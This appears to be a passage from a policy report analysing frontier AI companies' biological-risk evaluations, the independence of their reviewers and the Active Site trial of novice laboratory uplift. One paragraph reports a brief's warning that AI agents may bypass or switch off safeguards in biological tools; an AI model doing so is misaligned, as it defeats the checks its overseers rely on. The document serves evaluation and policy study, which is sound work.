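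All four members now describe at least some of their elicitation. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 with biological software, search tools and extra time to reason, and used versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. Meta sampled up to ten answers per task in one set of biological tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives the number of questions in several benchmarks and compares the model with 19 PhD-level scientists on one test and 12 on another. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier model's report for further details. This would earn no credit under STREAM, which requires everything to be in one document.

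The Future of Life Institute didn't score the reports against STREAM, so its findings don't show how many of the seven gaps have closed. On risk assessment, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. The five companies outside the Forum got a D- or an F. Members are therefore more open than their competitors. Membership may not be the reason, since the Forum admits only companies that already have some safety procedures.

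The index records whether each company has hired outside experts to check its dangerous-capability tests, including their accuracy, their quality and the company's interpretation of the results. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

Outside testing of models is more common. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran biological tests on GPT-5.5 before its release, and Meta also worked with SecureBio. An outside tester can discover that a model is more capable than the company thought, but it can't confirm that the company's own tests were sound unless it also sees the company's methods and raw results.

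An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, must see unredacted documents, and must report on whether the company has followed its own safety framework. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This would make something close to third-party attestation a legal requirement, although an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without judging the quality of its biological tests.

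European regulators have more power to demand information, but they also struggle to compare what they receive. In its October 2026 report on the EU AI Act, GovAI attributes this to the considerable freedom that the Act and its voluntary code of practice give developers over how they evaluate biological risks, how they document them and what they tell the EU's AI Office. One company may report how its model scored against human experts on a benchmark, while another reports an uplift trial that compared its model with internet search, and neither result can be converted into the other.

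GovAI identifies two further gaps. Companies have mostly tested models as the general public will use them and given less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which can change a model's biological risk. Regulators can also see little of how companies monitor and respond to worrying findings, before or after release. GovAI makes nine recommendations, and its priorities include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. These would help fix the inconsistencies in the Forum members' thresholds. But they would mainly help the AI Office, and the public would benefit only if companies or regulators published the results.

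### How independent are the reviewers?

Some of the people who assess the companies' reporting have ties to the Forum or its members. Two of STREAM's eight authors worked at SecureBio, which received money from the Forum's AI Safety Fund for its virology test. The three people who wrote the 2025 comparison had also helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that it had joined a consortium that will spend three years building evaluations for the EU's AI Office. The consortium also includes GovAI and Nemesys Insights, another of the Fund's grantees.

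Because of these ties, if SecureBio, GovAI and STREAM all call for more standardised testing, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones. SecureBio also has a business interest in how developers use its tests, and the o3 example assumes that SecureBio's recommended format is better. An evaluator that relies on companies for access and fees may soften its criticism without being asked.

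Even so, the findings hardly favour the funders. STREAM calls for details that the Forum's brief would withhold, and Reed and colleagues criticised three of the Forum's founders. They also published their reasons for each score, so sceptics can repeat the scoring. Readers need no special trust in SecureBio to confirm that a model report contains no example question.

Outside testing before a release requires more trust, because only the tester and the company see what happened. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. OpenAI lists SecureBio as having no role in its governance, but does not list it as free of financial ties or of material commercial dependency. Assessors need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and the company has the final say over what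 appears in its own report. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and decides how to summarise their findings.

SecureBio has published rules to protect its independence. It accepts money to cover its costs on some projects but not others, and it discloses which. It chooses its own methods, keeps some questions secret from developers and publishes its own report where that is safe, as it did for GPT-5.5. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable results. This limit is compatible with OpenAI's approval rule only if OpenAI uses that rule solely to protect confidential information, which outsiders can't easily check.

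Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Forum bringing its founders together and providing the initial funding. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing its main customer. It would still rely on the industry as a whole for money, so its independence would depend largely on whether the companies also chose the evaluators.

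## What does the evidence say about AI helping people cause biological harm?

By 2025 the best AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own fields, according to Luca Righetti of METR. If such scores carried over to laboratory work, a beginner with a chatbot would have something close to an expert adviser. Critics doubt that they do, and the Forum helped pay for the largest public experiment to test this.

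### Benchmarks and the laboratory

Doubts about the evidence predate o3. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, first released in December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing research and found much of it speculative or weak in method. They concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now dated, but researchers still question the methods. In the title of a 2025 analysis published by the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg ask whether AI companies' evaluations "actually measure" the risk of someone developing a bioweapon. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed hundreds of papers in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), mostly to examine how far test results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

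Much of the argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. A benchmark can't measure whether a model passes this on. Experts also write most benchmark questions, in technical language that a novice wouldn't know to use.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about what newer models can do. But recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, so progress on those tasks is still a good reason to run a more expensive test. Righetti argues that a company could use a benchmark to help rule out danger when models scored below experts, but needs other evidence now that models score above experts on most biology benchmarks.

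This criticism applies mainly to the member companies' tests, and to some extent to the benchmarks the Forum has funded.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation gave grants towards the work, which cost $1.9 million. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was one of the two senior authors.

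The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

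The five tasks used low-risk materials and together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
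|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference in the last row is one person. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its lead in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, that lead was 80% to 63% and was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped novices get started and make more progress, but not to have helped more of them finish.

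Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42 at a typical single task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 at the whole core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include no effect as well as a doubling.

The result is hard to interpret because the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group completed them. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a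 doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

A company that counted a doubling as significant uplift therefore couldn't use this trial to show that its model was below the threshold. But given the trial's results, a much larger effect, such as a fivefold increase, looks unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

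### How independent was the trial?

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results to determine whether and when to publish them. According to Hong and colleagues, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, which advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. The ten board members Active Site names include Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. A board that includes the funder's director is not independent of the funder in the ordinary sense of the word. The paper also thanks staff at the Forum and at all six member companies for help with the study's design and operations.

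There is little reason to doubt the trial's figures, because the data were strongly protected against interference. The funders had no authority over how Active Site designed or ran the trial. The researchers registered the main measure before the participants started work, and the analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The analysis code is public.

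Publishing a null result is less reassuring here than in a drug trial, where the company loses money if its product doesn't work. An AI company benefits from a finding that its models don't help people make viruses. The board's independence would have mattered most if the AI group had done far better, because Meserole would then have had to help decide whether to publish a finding that was both an information hazard and an embarrassment to the companies that fund the Forum. Registration would at least have made it harder to leave the trial unpublished without anyone noticing. But the Forum could have avoided the conflict by letting its representative comment on hazards without a say in publication, and it shouldn't have called the board independent.

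### Were the models too weak, or the conditions too artificial?

AI companies released new models during the trial, and its results were already six months old when they came out. The age of the models matters because of the findings in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), for which SecureBio and RAND researchers went back to the participants' chats and notebooks.

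Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI group did worse. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in that group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. This suggested that most of them had been held back by a lack of practical skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and that the models had frequently given wrong advice. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, about twice the success rate implied by the original count. Nobody can know how many of the others would have succeeded with better advice. But the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, so a new trial could find more uplift.

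SecureBio has also argued that inexperience was never much of a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this view, since more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which specialists had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But very few people in either group managed the whole core sequence, which gives some support to the opposing view.

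Other critics object to the conditions. Participants couldn't email an expert or post a question on a forum, and could work only during the sessions. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. A determined attacker would face none of these limits and would have more time to learn. But the participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and models with their safety classifiers switched off, all of which an attacker would have to obtain. Righetti thinks researchers don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

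More frequent trials would help with ageing models, and Righetti suggests running them about twice a year alongside the quicker tests companies do before each release. He says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff, since the first trial took four people more than a year. Money could also be an obstacle for the Forum, because one trial costs nearly two-thirds of its 2025 operating revenue, though the sum is trivial for its members. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study.

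### Should researchers be testing experts instead?

Some critics think the trial should have studied experts instead of novices. They argue that experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model long before novices do. If companies wait for novices to succeed, the warning may come too late. Past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that a senior government biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

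Defenders of novice trials reply that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if they could. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 with biology doctorates. On these invented assumptions, novices would be the larger danger unless an expert were about 1,500 times as likely to succeed. Experts could well have that advantage while novices have almost no chance of success, but would quickly lose it if AI gave novices a realistic chance. The calculation leaves out the many people with some training, such as biology graduates, whom AI might help past one or two obstacles.

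Both groups therefore need testing, experts for early warning and novices to show when the number of possible attackers is about to grow. Righetti agrees that trials with experts are essential, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit and differ widely in skill, and success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. Anthropic has tested people with biology doctorates on a written virus-reconstruction exercise. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5, those who used the model scored about twice as well as those with only the internet. This suggests that experts benefit from AI, at least on written work.

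### Forecasts and other trials

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. Specialist knowledge of laboratory work evidently didn't help people predict how novices would perform.

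The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. This modest change seems about right for a trial with so little statistical power. If the trial were repeated, they expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low now that Rodriguez and colleagues have shown how much the models' advice has improved.

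Studies of computer-based work have found larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology benchmarks to complete either with AI or with the internet alone, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The critic is right that the multiple makes the effect sound larger than it was. Still, AI helped far more in this study, where people only had to give an answer, than in the Active Site trial, where they had to act on it.

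In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, employees with no laboratory experience carried out laboratory work. The pilot had only about ten participants, so it could test whether such a study was practical but couldn't measure with any precision how much AI helped.

In July 2026, Amazon, a Forum member, published a larger study of written plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with help from an unreleased model and some with only the internet. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers found no "material" uplift for biology but did find it for radiological weapons. They say Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

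The study also puts a number on "material", which the Forum's thresholds brief did not do. The improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one they already had. This is a welcome step towards a definition that other companies could adopt or dispute, but the standard is demanding. A model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would count as providing no material uplift. The grades are also experts' guesses about what would have worked, since nobody carried out the plans.

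Public alarm has grown faster than this evidence. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that technology companies were scrambling to reduce the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism. The summary in Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) quotes an immunologist's warning that "all it will take is one screw-up", but mentions no new trial. The warnings may be justified, but they are expert opinion, not measurements of what people can do with the newest models.

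### Experts, AI agents and accidents

The workstream no longer considers only novices. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological software describes two dangers. Agents could choose and run tools that a non-expert couldn't use alone, and they could help experts design something more harmful than they could otherwise make. The brief also raises the possibility that agents will carry out parts of a biological project with little human involvement, which would make harmful work harder to notice or stop.

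This answers part of the criticism about experts, and it changes what companies ought to test. Active Site measured what a person could do with a chatbot's advice. With an agent, the person may contribute much less, so a similar trial could miss most of the risk. The Forum recommends testing models and biological tools together, and monitoring an agent's actions as well as its conversations. It warns that safeguards built into the tools probably won't be enough, because an agent may bypass them or switch them off. The recommendations are sensible, but the brief doesn't propose a particular test or a threshold for experts or agents, and the members' shared threshold still concerns non-experts.

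The brief doesn't discuss laboratory accidents. GovAI argues in its August 2026 report that AI will lead more people to attempt advanced biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with no harmful intent and little safety training. The Active Site results make this concern more concrete, because AI helped novices get further into procedures that most of them couldn't finish. Outside a supervised trial, such novices might be handling dangerous material without knowing how to contain it. An uplift trial that counts only completed tasks would record these attempts as failures.

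GovAI wants companies to require proof of biosafety measures before they give anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities. It also proposes a central register of AI-related accidents and near misses. For automated laboratories, it proposes containment standards that include rules on when an experiment must stop for review. The Forum could help with the proof requirement without waiting for a government, since its July brief already suggests that companies give trusted users access to biological tools before anyone else.
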